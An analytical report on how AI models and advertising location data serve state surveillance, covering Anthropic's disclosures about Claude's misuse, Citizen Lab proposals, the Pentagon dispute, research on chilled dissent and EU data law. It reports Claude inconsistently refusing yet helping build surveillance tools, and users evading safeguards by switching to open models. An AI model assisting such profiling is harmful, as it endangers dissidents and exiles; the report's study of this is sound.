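Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude to surveil or profile people without their consent, or to violate anyone's civil liberties. Claude followed these rules unevenly. It refused several requests in the Syrian case, including one for help with covert interrogation. In one Chinese case, it refused to produce a weekly "stability maintenance" report, but the same user later got the guidance naming 10 people. In another, it complied over many sessions.

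Claude likewise refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped to build many of their surveillance tools. Requests for software are harder to judge than requests to profile someone, because a database of customers needs much the same code as a database of dissidents. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had not worked uniformly and said it was using the findings to improve them.

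Even a consistent refusal may only send the user elsewhere. ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese police user plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

Anthropic banned every account it connected with the surveillance cases. The consultant in the Mali case lost access to Claude, but the ban did not affect Lakana 360 because it runs on the agency's own computers with other AI models. Klein told Axios that other users had moved to open models, which anyone can download and run privately, when Anthropic's safeguards made their work too difficult.

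Refusals and bans can still make surveillance slower and more expensive. Someone who switches to a weaker model may make more mistakes or need more staff, and Anthropic stopped S2T before S2T had finished its system. But no company can ban someone from a model they have already downloaded, and small open models are good enough for some of this work. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, one came close to GPT-4o at guessing people's politics.

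### Three proposals for AI companies

Three Citizen Lab researchers analysed Anthropic's cases in October. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) call on the leading AI companies to stop repressive governments from using American technology against people in other countries. Transnational repression means a government's efforts to silence critics who live abroad.

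Earlier warnings about AI and transnational repression relied mostly on what the technology could do in theory, so the researchers welcome the detail Anthropic provided. They also stress that it reflects only what one company could detect over a short period. It leaves out anyone who used Gemini or ran Qwen on a police server. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may have similar users, but nobody can compare the companies without a standard form of reporting.

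*生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a Chinese summary by the anoni.net community, sets out their recommendations. AI companies should treat transnational repression as a separate category of threat and act in three areas:

- **Disclosure and notification:** publish what they find and warn the communities affected.
- **Detection and refusal:** look for combinations of activities that suggest repression, such as monitoring social media while also locating people, inferring their politics and noting their weaknesses.
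- **Preserving evidence:** keep detailed records, including who was responsible, for later lawsuits and criminal investigations.

Google and Apple already warn users they believe state-backed attackers have targeted. An AI company often can't, because the person being profiled may never have used its product and the company may have no contact details for them. The researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages and formats they can understand. This would reach more people, but it could also frighten many who were never targets, which is partly what the government wants.

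Looking for combinations of activities should work better than searching for words such as "dissident", which an official can avoid. But human rights investigators and academics do some of the same things, such as studying networks of accounts and working out where people are. Suppose 100 of a company's 10 million users are running repressive operations, and a detector flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 of those 100 users and about 10,000 others, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. Staff would have to review each alert before banning anyone.

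The third proposal creates a risk of its own, because records that could help a victim in court would also contain the files compiled on victims, and a hacker or a government with a court order might obtain them. The researchers acknowledge that what companies should keep depends on local law and is still disputed. The anoni.net summary reports finding no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI as of 8 November.

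### The Pentagon dispute over domestic surveillance

Anthropic's best-known dispute about surveillance has been with the US government. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its ordinary one and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The surveillance ban does not protect someone without US citizenship, such as an exile in Berlin.

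That autumn, the department demanded that Anthropic drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California records both sides' arguments.

Anthropic argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance of Americans that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the current laws. It also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the government can already buy information about ordinary Americans and AI could combine it, Tom's Hardware reported. On this view, a promise to obey the law offers little protection while agencies can legally buy information they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

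The department argued that the law and elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. The under secretary Emil Michael said the company had suggested that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception. A government has good reason not to depend on a company's permission in an emergency, and voters can't remove a chief executive whose rules they dislike. But voters also can't easily judge secret surveillance, even when it is lawful.

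On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, and they have reached different results:

- **California:** On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and exceeded its powers. It added that the department was free to choose another supplier.
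- **Washington, D.C.:** On 25 September, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government in a case about a separate designation under different rules. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. This only partly addresses the fear of the judges in Washington, because the company could train its next model differently. The department tests each new model before using it, and the California court noted that the government had not explained in its records why those tests would be insufficient.

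Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

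The legal fight is over how the government treated Anthropic, and a win for the company would not prevent the mass surveillance of Americans. The restriction was only a contract term, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic also could not see what the military typed into Claude, so the monitoring that exposed users in China, Iran and Mali would not have revealed a breach. Hegseth told the company in February that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns.

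## Does surveillance of this kind suppress dissent?

Surveillance can reduce dissent by helping a government remove particular people, for example by arresting an organiser before a protest. It can also frighten others into keeping quiet. The best evidence on removal comes from China, where counties with new surveillance systems arrested more activists and police facial recognition seems to have reduced unrest. The evidence on fear is more mixed. People change their behaviour when they learn that someone may be watching, but sometimes only for a while.

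The main studies cover police databases, cameras and internet access, and none isolates the effect of advertising data. They therefore show what better information does for a government in general.

### Arresting opponents instead of buying off the public

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) argues that a government that can't tell who its opponents are has a reason to keep the whole public reasonably content. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so an authoritarian government cannot distinguish committed opponents from the mildly dissatisfied. It can fund welfare and public services for everyone, which wins over the mildly dissatisfied and leaves the committed with too few allies for a large protest. Once surveillance reveals who the committed opponents are, arresting them becomes cheaper. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and less generous services.

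Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase combined population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks at places such as hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted person who wanted to petition the authorities booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

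Some counties got the system earlier than others, so Xu could use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in counties without the system from the change over the same period in counties that got it. If security spending rose by 30% in counties that got the system and 20% in those that did not, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. The method assumes that without the system, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

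Xu used the budgets of about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007 to estimate that the first phase raised public security spending by 11.6%. When Xu accounted for each county's spending in the previous year, the estimate was 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties with the system, as the theory predicts.

Xu measured arrests using a US government commission's database of Chinese political prisoners from 2006 to 2017. About 660 counties and city districts had piloted the cameras, and police in each arrested roughly 0.1 more activists a year than they otherwise would have. The average was 0.13, so the rate nearly doubled. That is one extra prisoner per county every ten years, or about 60 a year across all the pilot areas. These arrests could still matter a great deal if the police targeted organisers.

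But Xu measured arrests and spending, not protests, so the study does not show that dissent fell. The database lists only prisoners whom outsiders have heard about. The government also didn't pick areas at random. To identify the places that finished the first phase early, Xu used awards that the ministry gave police forces for completing it, and a force that won an award may have been about to get more money anyway.

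By 2017 the gap in arrests between pilot areas and other areas had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from the system, but could not test either explanation.

A government can also punish identified opponents without arresting them. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and gave officials the list in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. Research cited by Xu found that the earnings of voters identified as opponents fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

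### Facial recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied unrest in Chinese prefectures from 2014 to 2020. It combined news-based records of protests, demands and threats with a database of almost three million government contracts. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these contracts with companies that make facial-recognition software.

Police bought more facial recognition software in the three months after unrest, so a simple comparison would mislead, because places with a lot of the software would tend to be places with a lot of unrest. The study instead used the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets. It identified the weather conditions that usually go with unrest, then tested whether the same conditions produced less of it where the police already had more facial recognition.

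Where past police purchases of facial recognition were higher by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ, the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest was a quarter smaller. That estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly no reduction to a reduction of half. The reduction was larger where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, but cameras without the software made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that technology-minded local governments simply have less unrest.

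The weather is random, but police choose whether to buy facial recognition, and a force that buys it may also recruit more informants or put more pressure on local employers. Beraja and colleagues ruled out some alternatives, including differences in police hiring and in local politicians' career ambitions, but they could not check every one. Their result also doesn't show whether police picked out the organisers or whether people saw the cameras and stayed at home.

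*Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) presents Han Zhang's argument that data alone does not prevent protest, and that authoritarian governments have relied on local police and neighbourhood workers to act on it. Technology may reduce the number of people needed. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. But a government that has a list of exiles' phones in Berlin has no police there to arrest the owners, so it depends more on fear.

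### Targeted killings in Syria

In Syria's civil war, better information may have helped the government choose whom to kill. Gohdes (2014) compared killings in provinces with different levels of internet access. The killers had selected the victim in one in four killings where the internet was fully accessible, compared with less than one in ten where there was no internet. A likely reason is that people who go online reveal who they are, whom they know and what they think. Gohdes found the same pattern in later work that used software to classify the killings.

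These figures are shares of deaths, so a higher share of targeted killings doesn't necessarily mean more of them. A province with 1,000 deaths, 8% of them targeted, has 80 targeted killings, while one with 200 deaths, 25% of them targeted, has 50. The government could also cut off the internet before attacking an area. The attack would then explain the high share of indiscriminate deaths, whatever officials knew about the people living there. Nobody recorded every killing, so the figures could be wrong if one kind was easier to document in areas with internet access.

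### What people stopped reading after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much of the world's internet traffic the agency could monitor. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) used the disclosures to test whether people avoid lawful reading when they think a government is watching.

He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related terms on a US government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Readers had opened them 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the monthly views before the disclosures and another to those after, then looked for a sudden drop between the two lines and a change in slope.

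Views dropped immediately by more than 30%. Much of the variation in the data came from the article on Hamas, which attracted about a million readers a month during two wars in Gaza. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 25%, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month. This suggests a lasting effect, but the change in trend was not significant when the Hamas article was included.

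Overall traffic to English Wikipedia also fell by 15% that June. Subtracting this leaves a drop of about 10 percentage points that might be due to fear. Penney had no true control group, because the disclosures could have affected every reader. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have drawn extra readers to articles about terrorism, which would make the fall in June look larger.

Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The typical person was therefore not especially worried, but a worried minority could still account for a 10% drop. An earlier study by Marthews and Tucker, which Penney built on, found that Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell 5% after the disclosures.

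Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 experiment tested whether people would express an opinion, which is closer to dissent than reading an encyclopaedia. She showed American internet users a made-up Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State, and reminded some of them that the government could monitor what they did online. Among people who got the reminder and thought such surveillance was justified, those who believed most Americans disagreed with them were less willing to speak up. However, she measured what people said they would do, and none of them risked prison.

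### Exiles who keep quiet

Exiles have more to fear, because their government may punish relatives who stayed behind. The sociologist Dana Moss reported in a 2016 article that fear of informants and of reprisals at home had kept many Libyan and Syrian activists in the United States and Britain from publicly opposing their governments before the 2011 uprisings.

Many exiles then spoke out, and Moss identified three reasons. Violence at home meant that silence no longer protected their relatives. Some exiles felt obliged to share the risks that others were taking. And some stopped believing that the government could carry out its threats, so their fear had depended partly on how capable they thought it was.

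In its 2022 interviews with exiles and other activists in Canada, Citizen Lab also found that online threats and surveillance harmed people's well-being and made it harder for them to campaign. Interviews like these can explain why people withdraw, but not how many do. Researchers usually find exiles through their activism, so they are likely to miss those who have given it up completely. The people interviewed also faced informants, hacking and threats to their families, and nobody can separate their fear of these from any fear of phone tracking.

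### Fear that fades, and people who adapt

Other research has found weaker or shorter effects. Sören Preibusch, whose work Penney summarises, studied Bing searches and use of Tor, a browser that hides a user's identity. People began protecting their privacy more after Snowden's disclosures, but the change "faded quickly". In a 2013 experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform. However, their participants had chosen whether to accept that risk, and such exposure is much less frightening than a visit from the police.

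People in China may get used to surveillance too. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another, but that this effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk. A student who expects to be punished for breaking a rule may be less careful after breaking it by accident and hearing nothing.

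Digital surveillance may also provoke less resentment than older methods. For *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) gave college students in two regions of China different information about how the authorities watch people. Digital surveillance damaged their trust in other people less than in-person surveillance did, perhaps because no person was intruding on their lives. A government could therefore collect much more information before people objected.

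Many people don't know how much their government collects. Guo and Kostka point out in *Knowing Is Disturbing* that authoritarian governments largely hide digital surveillance and censorship, and use propaganda to make them seem normal. Secret surveillance can help police find an organiser, but it can't deter people who have never heard of it. A government that wants to use it to frighten people has to reveal something about it, and careful opponents can then leave their phones at home. Few people outside the industry have heard of tools that track phones with advertising data, so these tools probably help find people more than they scare them, at least until the press reports on them.

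Surveillance can even encourage dissent. In the theoretical model in Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent*, surveillance creates fear because people expect a better-informed government to repress more. But when people also have access to public information, surveillance can help them coordinate and strengthen their reasons to act. The model does not establish how often such a backlash happens. Some evidence about when it happens comes from a study of Guatemalan police archives, cited by Xu, which found that repeated repression of secret organising could destroy opposition groups, while repression of protests already under way led to more dissent. Identifying organisers early is therefore especially dangerous for a movement, and profiling could make this easier.

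A group that adapts to surveillance by moving from a public page to an encrypted chat may be safer, but it will find it harder to reach strangers. In Xinjiang, police also treated using some of the safer tools as suspicious in itself.

### Why a bad system can still silence people

Someone deciding whether to criticise the government has to guess how much doing so adds to the risk of punishment. Let *p* be the chance of punishment after speaking out and *q* the chance after staying silent. If punishment would cost the person *C*, and speaking out is worth *V* to them, they have a reason to stay silent when:

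(p − q) × C > V

Deterrence depends on the difference between a person's chance of being punished if they speak out and their chance if they stay silent. A system can therefore be a strong deterrent even if its list is very inaccurate. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of one million speak out, and that the police punish everyone the software flags.

| Chance of a flag after speaking out | Chance of a flag after staying silent | Risk added by speaking out | Share of the list who spoke out |
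|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 80 points | 0.9% |
| 30% | 10% | 20 points | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% | None | 0.1% |

In every row, more than 99% of the people on the list have not spoken out. An official would consider all three lists very poor, but in the first row a person who speaks out is nine times as likely to be listed as one who stays silent. Staying silent fails to reduce the risk only in the last row, where the software is no better than a lottery. Errors still hurt the government because they narrow the gap between the two risks and anger people who did nothing. In modelling cited by Xu, targeted repression deterred protest better than random repression did.

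Nobody outside the security service knows *p* or *q*, so people act on what they believe. Suppose that, for a student, being expelled would be 50 times as bad as publishing an article would be good. If the true added risk is one in 1,000, the expected harm is 0.05 times the value of the article, and the student should publish. But if the student believes the added risk is one in ten, the expected harm seems to be five times the value, and the student keeps quiet. A few publicised arrests could create that belief, even if the police found those people through an informer and falsely claimed to have used an app.

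Inaccurate profiling can also deter more than criticism. If people don't know what the software counts as suspicious, they may stop calling relatives abroad, delete a prayer app or avoid a friend who talks about politics. If the rules were clear, they could keep doing whatever was allowed.

This kind of control is also fragile because it depends on belief. The exiles Moss studied spoke out partly because they stopped thinking their governments could reach them. Stories about absurd surveillance mistakes might have a similar effect, but only if people hear them. Xinjiang's police platform flagged people who had already died, and officials recorded this in an internal bulletin that the public did not see for more than two years.

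## How far does European law protect data that reveals political views?

European Union law gives people strong rights over data about their political opinions when a company holds it, but few when an intelligence service does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an advertising company usually needs a person's explicit consent to use such data. The regulation does not apply to an intelligence service working on national security, even if the companies that supplied the data broke the law.

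Suppose a woman in Budapest opens a free weather app at an opposition rally. The app auctions its advertising space by sending out a bid request with her phone's advertising ID, IP address and coordinates. One bidder keeps a copy and sells it to a data broker, who sells it to the maker of a tool like Webloc. An intelligence officer later uses the tool to list the phones that were at the rally.

| Who has the data | Main rules | Who enforces them | Where protection ends |
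|---|---|---|---|
| App | ePrivacy Directive and GDPR | National regulators, mainly data protection authorities | When the data leaves the phone |
| Auction companies | GDPR | Data protection authorities | When a bidder keeps a copy |
| Data broker | GDPR | The same authorities, if they can reach the company | At a broker abroad that ignores them |
| Surveillance vendor | GDPR | The same authorities | When a security agency searches the data |
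| Police | Law Enforcement Directive and national law | Data protection authorities in all but two EU countries | Where national law permits the search |
| Intelligence service | National law and the European Convention on Human Rights | Ministers, parliaments and courts, depending on the country | Where national oversight fails |

### Data that gives away an opinion

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data "revealing" a person's political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or trade union membership, unless an exception applies. It also protects data about health and sexuality, among other things. Lawyers call all of this special category data. The most important exception for advertising is explicit consent. Another covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, as a speaker at a political rally might have done.

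The woman's political opinions can only be inferred from her coordinates, so her protection depends on how broadly courts interpret "reveal". In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted it broadly, holding that Article 9 covers data from which someone can deduce a protected trait (case C-184/20). The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his interests for publication online. The declaration included his partner's name, from which readers could deduce his sexual orientation.

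In July 2023 the Court applied this to online tracking, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21). It held that Meta could be processing special category data when it linked a user's account to their visits to websites or apps connected with a protected trait, whether or not the conclusion about the user was correct or Meta had wanted to draw one. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, Article 9 applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. The Court also held that people do not make their interests public just by visiting a website.

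Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded the privacy group noyb, brought another case against Meta (C-446/21). He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In October 2024 the Court held that this did not allow Meta to choose his advertisements using other data about his orientation, gathered from outside apps and websites. It also held that Meta could not use all the data it held to target advertising without limits on time or type of data. By the same logic, giving one speech against the government does not allow advertisers to track the speaker's other political activity.

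None of these judgments concerned location data from a phone at a rally. Under the 2023 ruling, data can reveal political views in the legal sense even if the conclusion drawn from it is wrong, so an advertising company would have a weak defence in arguing that a police officer or someone waiting for a bus would have the same coordinates. A better defence is that the company did not know a rally was taking place. The coordinates are most clearly special category data once someone matches them to a list of demonstrations, and less clearly so while they are one record among billions.

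### Consent for a weather forecast

The ePrivacy Directive, an older law that applies alongside the GDPR, requires companies to get consent before reading information stored on a phone, such as the advertising ID, unless the service the user chose needs it. A weather app needs a rough location to produce a forecast, but it doesn't need to send that location to bidders.

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific and informed, and people must be able to withdraw it. For special category data it must also be explicit. A woman who taps "accept" on a notice about personalised advertising has probably not explicitly agreed to let strangers work out which rallies she attends. She also can't see what leaves her phone, so she is unlikely to complain to a regulator.

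### Who is responsible in an auction

The clearest ruling on the auction stage concerns the dating app Grindr and the advertising marketplace Xandr. Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, fined Xandr in October 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, the Norwegian authority found that Xandr had processed users' advertising IDs, IP addresses and the fact that they used Grindr. It treated this as data about their sexual orientation. Using an opposition party's app would presumably reveal political opinions in the same way.

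Rijo (2026) reports in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* that Xandr defended itself by saying it had merely done what Grindr told it to do, and that asking users for permission was Grindr's job. The Norwegian authority replied that Xandr had made its own decisions about the data and profited from it. The consent Grindr obtained was invalid, and Xandr should have checked it. Under the decision, every company that shares responsibility for the data must verify for itself that the consent is valid and covers its own use of the data.

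If other regulators follow this reasoning, an auction company could no longer rely on an app's assurance that its users had agreed. But Xandr can still appeal, and a Norwegian decision does not bind authorities elsewhere.

The industry usually passes on people's choices through the Transparency and Consent Framework, run by its association, IAB Europe. When someone answers a consent notice, the system encodes their answers as a string of characters and sends it to the companies in the auction. In February 2022 Belgium's data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000, finding that the framework did not meet the GDPR's requirements and that the association shared responsibility for it.

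IAB Europe appealed, and the Belgian court referred questions to the Court of Justice. In March 2024, the Court of Justice held (C-604/22) that the string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that IAB Europe can be jointly responsible for how the framework records people's choices, but is not automatically responsible for what other companies later do with the data.

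In May 2025 the Brussels Market Court annulled the original decision because of procedural failings, but it agreed with much of the authority's reasoning and kept the fine. It did not hold IAB Europe responsible for the auctions themselves, so a regulator that wants to stop misuse in the auctions must pursue the companies that run them or receive the data.

The string also does not prevent a bidder from ignoring the choices it records. Discover-Tech, the company behind the advertisements in the Al Jazeera attack, was an approved vendor in this system until October 2026.

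### The broker and the maker of Webloc

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule prohibits companies from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. Citizen Lab argues that selling advertising data to governments for surveillance breaks this rule, because people were told their data would be used for a quite different purpose.

Cobwebs, which developed Webloc, described the data in 2021 documents as collected with consent and in compliance with the GDPR, while its 2020 brochure offers help in finding "anonymous threat actors". Citizen Lab considers it unlikely that any company in the chain has valid consent for surveillance. It also rejects the idea that such data is anonymous, because the GDPR treats location records linked to an advertising ID as personal data. Cobwebs would struggle to argue that the data is anonymous because it sells a tool for identifying phone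 owners.

Penlink, which now sells Webloc, told Citizen Lab that it complies with US state privacy laws, but did not address European law. No European court has tested Citizen Lab's analysis, and a regulator would first need to find out where Webloc's data comes from.

The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU that monitor people's behaviour inside it, so a Florida data broker that does this must comply even if it has no European office. Collecting fines from such companies is harder. Several European authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, but the company says the GDPR does not apply to it.

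Penlink may be easier for regulators to reach. Cobwebs had a German subsidiary, which took Penlink's name after the merger, and Citizen Lab linked 71 servers in Germany and the Netherlands to Cobwebs' systems. The servers' location gives the German and Dutch authorities a place to start, though it doesn't show what the servers store or who uses them. Citizen Lab wants data protection authorities to investigate everyone in Webloc's supply chain without waiting for a complaint.

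### Police and intelligence services

If the officer searching for the woman's phone is a police officer investigating a crime, the EU's Law Enforcement Directive applies. Police may process data revealing political opinions only when strictly necessary and with safeguards for the person's rights. National law must usually authorise such processing. Listing everyone at a lawful rally to find one pickpocket would be hard to justify under that standard.

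A data protection authority can investigate, but it needs a reason to look, and few European police forces will say whether they have Webloc.

If the officer works for an intelligence service, EU law largely does not apply. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", and both the GDPR and the police directive exclude activities outside the scope of EU law.

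In October 2020, the Court of Justice held in *Privacy International* (C-623/17) and *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18) that EU law applies when a government orders telephone or internet companies to keep data or hand it over, even for national security. But when a state intercepts communications itself, without placing a duty on those companies, the interception may be covered only by national law and human rights law.

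A purchase is hard to place in this division, because the agency does not compel the seller to hand over data. The seller is still bound by the GDPR, so a regulator could punish it for the sale, but the GDPR would not require the agency to delete the data it bought. An agency can therefore face fewer EU restrictions when it buys data than when it demands the same data from a phone company.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, still applies. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court, hears complaints against intelligence services. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), it found that Hungary's rules on secret surveillance lacked sufficient safeguards, partly because a government minister approved the surveillance without independent control. But a case there can take years, and people usually have to go through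 their national courts first.

Journalists have some extra protection under the European Media Freedom Act, which restricts the use of spyware against them. But the Act defines spyware as software that exploits security flaws in devices. A search in Webloc does not access the phone, so the restriction probably does not apply.

### What happened in Hungary

Hungary is a good test of these safeguards because its domestic intelligence service had Webloc from at least 2022, under a government that had used spyware against journalists. In January 2022, Hungary's data protection authority concluded that the government's use of Pegasus spyware was lawful.

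In Hungary, the justice minister was the main outside check on secret surveillance for national security. Between 2010 and April 2026, ministers approved 18,906 requests and refused 50, or about one in 380, according to Népszava's *Kiadták az adatokat, csaknem 19 ezer titkos megfigyelést engedélyeztek* (2026). More than 10,000 of the approvals went to the Constitution Protection Office, the domestic intelligence service.

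The new government says that the services made requests without good reason, although a low refusal rate on its own could mean that the requests were justified. On 4 December 2026 Prime Minister Péter Magyar, who had defeated Viktor Orbán that spring, announced the results of an internal review. An interim report to parliament found that the services had watched government critics and the opposition without grounds, according to B.T.'s *Magyar* (2026).

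According to ta3's *Magyar odkryl podozrenia zo zneužívania tajných služieb počas Orbána* (2026), the review identified 40 cases that could lead to legal action, and the people watched may include journalists, influencers and politicians. The review also covers operations against Magyar's own party, Tisza. Magyar has an interest in exposing his predecessor, and outsiders cannot check the report because it is still classified. But the Constitution Protection Office was reviewing its own past work.

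Neither news report mentions Webloc, so it is unknown whether officers used advertising data in any of the 40 cases, or whether they needed the minister's permission to search that data. The review came only after voters had changed the government. No EU regulator had stopped the surveillance, and nobody is known to have discovered through a GDPR request that a service had searched for their phone.

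Szabolcs Panyi, the journalist who worked with Citizen Lab to reveal Hungary's use of Webloc, has asked the country's intelligence services for their files on him. Népszava's *Panyi Szabolcs kikérte a róla szóló megfigyelési anyagokat, de nem járt sikerrel* (2026) reports that the Constitution Protection Office, under leadership appointed by the new government, refused him access in August. A second service had not replied by its deadline. If an advertising company held the same files, the GDPR would give him a right to a copy, with some exceptions.

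### Newer laws on advertising and AI

The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling with special category data. The ban applies even if the person consents, so Facebook may not use an inference that someone opposes the government to choose which advertisements to show them. The European Commission enforces the ban against the largest platforms, and national authorities supervise the others.

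But the ban covers only platforms that publish their users' content, such as social networks, and exempts small ones. It doesn't cover an ordinary weather app or an advertising exchange. It also restricts only what a platform shows, so it would not stop a company from inferring the woman's politics and selling the result.

Since October 2025, a separate regulation has set stricter rules for political advertising. Advertisers may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if they collected it directly from the person and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The regulation also forbids profiling with special category data for these advertisements. Meta and Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU rather than apply the rules, so opposition parties lost one way to reach voters.

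This regulation covers persuasion by parties, candidates and campaigners, so it would not have applied to the advertisements in the Al Jazeera attack, which looked like ordinary product advertising.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited some AI systems that infer political opinions, but only those that use biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour such as the face or the way they walk. A company may not sell software that guesses a protester's party from their face, but the Act does not ban software that makes the same guess from posts, browsing history or visits to rallies, which are much better evidence of what someone thinks.

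The GDPR still restricts private companies that use software to infer political views from posts and browsing, and the AI Act treats some police profiling as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. Extending the AI Act's ban to this software would cover companies and perhaps police, but not intelligence services, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security.

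### Better enforcement or an end to the auctions

Defenders of the GDPR argue that it already prohibits most of what happened to the woman's data, and that authorities have failed to enforce it. The Xandr case supports them. Norway's authority took 2,453 days to reach a decision, and the file records no step for 1,702 of them, according to Rijo (2026) in *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine*. The authority then reduced the fine because of its own delay. Xandr meanwhile deleted records about its use of Grindr data, although it knew it was under investigation.

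The fine of 92 million kroner, or about €8.5 million, was also small for a company owned by Microsoft. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The authority used Xandr's revenue, which gave a limit of €20 million, while 4% of Microsoft's revenue would have been more than $10 billion. Companies might check consent before trading data if decisions were faster and penalties were on that scale.

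Critics reply that enforcement cannot make consent work in an ad auction, because users cannot know who will receive their data or what the recipients will do with it. In noyb's *Privacy win* (2026), Finn Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council says it is hard to see how surveillance-based advertising can be lawful if consent has to be informed and meaningful. noyb says advertising companies hardly ever obtain valid consent.

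The number of recipients makes the problem worse. Suppose a bid request reaches 500 companies, and each has a 99% chance of using the data only as agreed. If they act independently, the chance that all of them do so is less than 1% (0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%). A hostile actor needs only one company that breaks the agreement. Withdrawing consent later would not help the woman much, since an intelligence service may already have her location.

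Strict enforcement would probably bring about much the same result the critics want. If each company in an auction had to prove that the user understood and accepted its particular use of the data, the auctions could no longer send identifiers and coordinates to hundreds of bidders. Advertisers could still choose advertisements by the subject of a page, without learning who was reading it. That would protect people better than a right to complain afterwards, because an intelligence service can't buy data that nobody has collected.

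### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the package aims to cut compliance costs by a projected €5 billion by 2029. An earlier leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that reveals a trait directly, undoing much of the 2022 ruling, but the Commission left that change out of its proposal.

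The most important proposal for advertising data was a new definition of personal data. The Commission wanted to exempt pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, when the company holding it could not reasonably identify the person. noyb warned that this would take advertising IDs outside the GDPR. A bidder could say it saw only a code, even if a broker further along the chain could match that code to a name.

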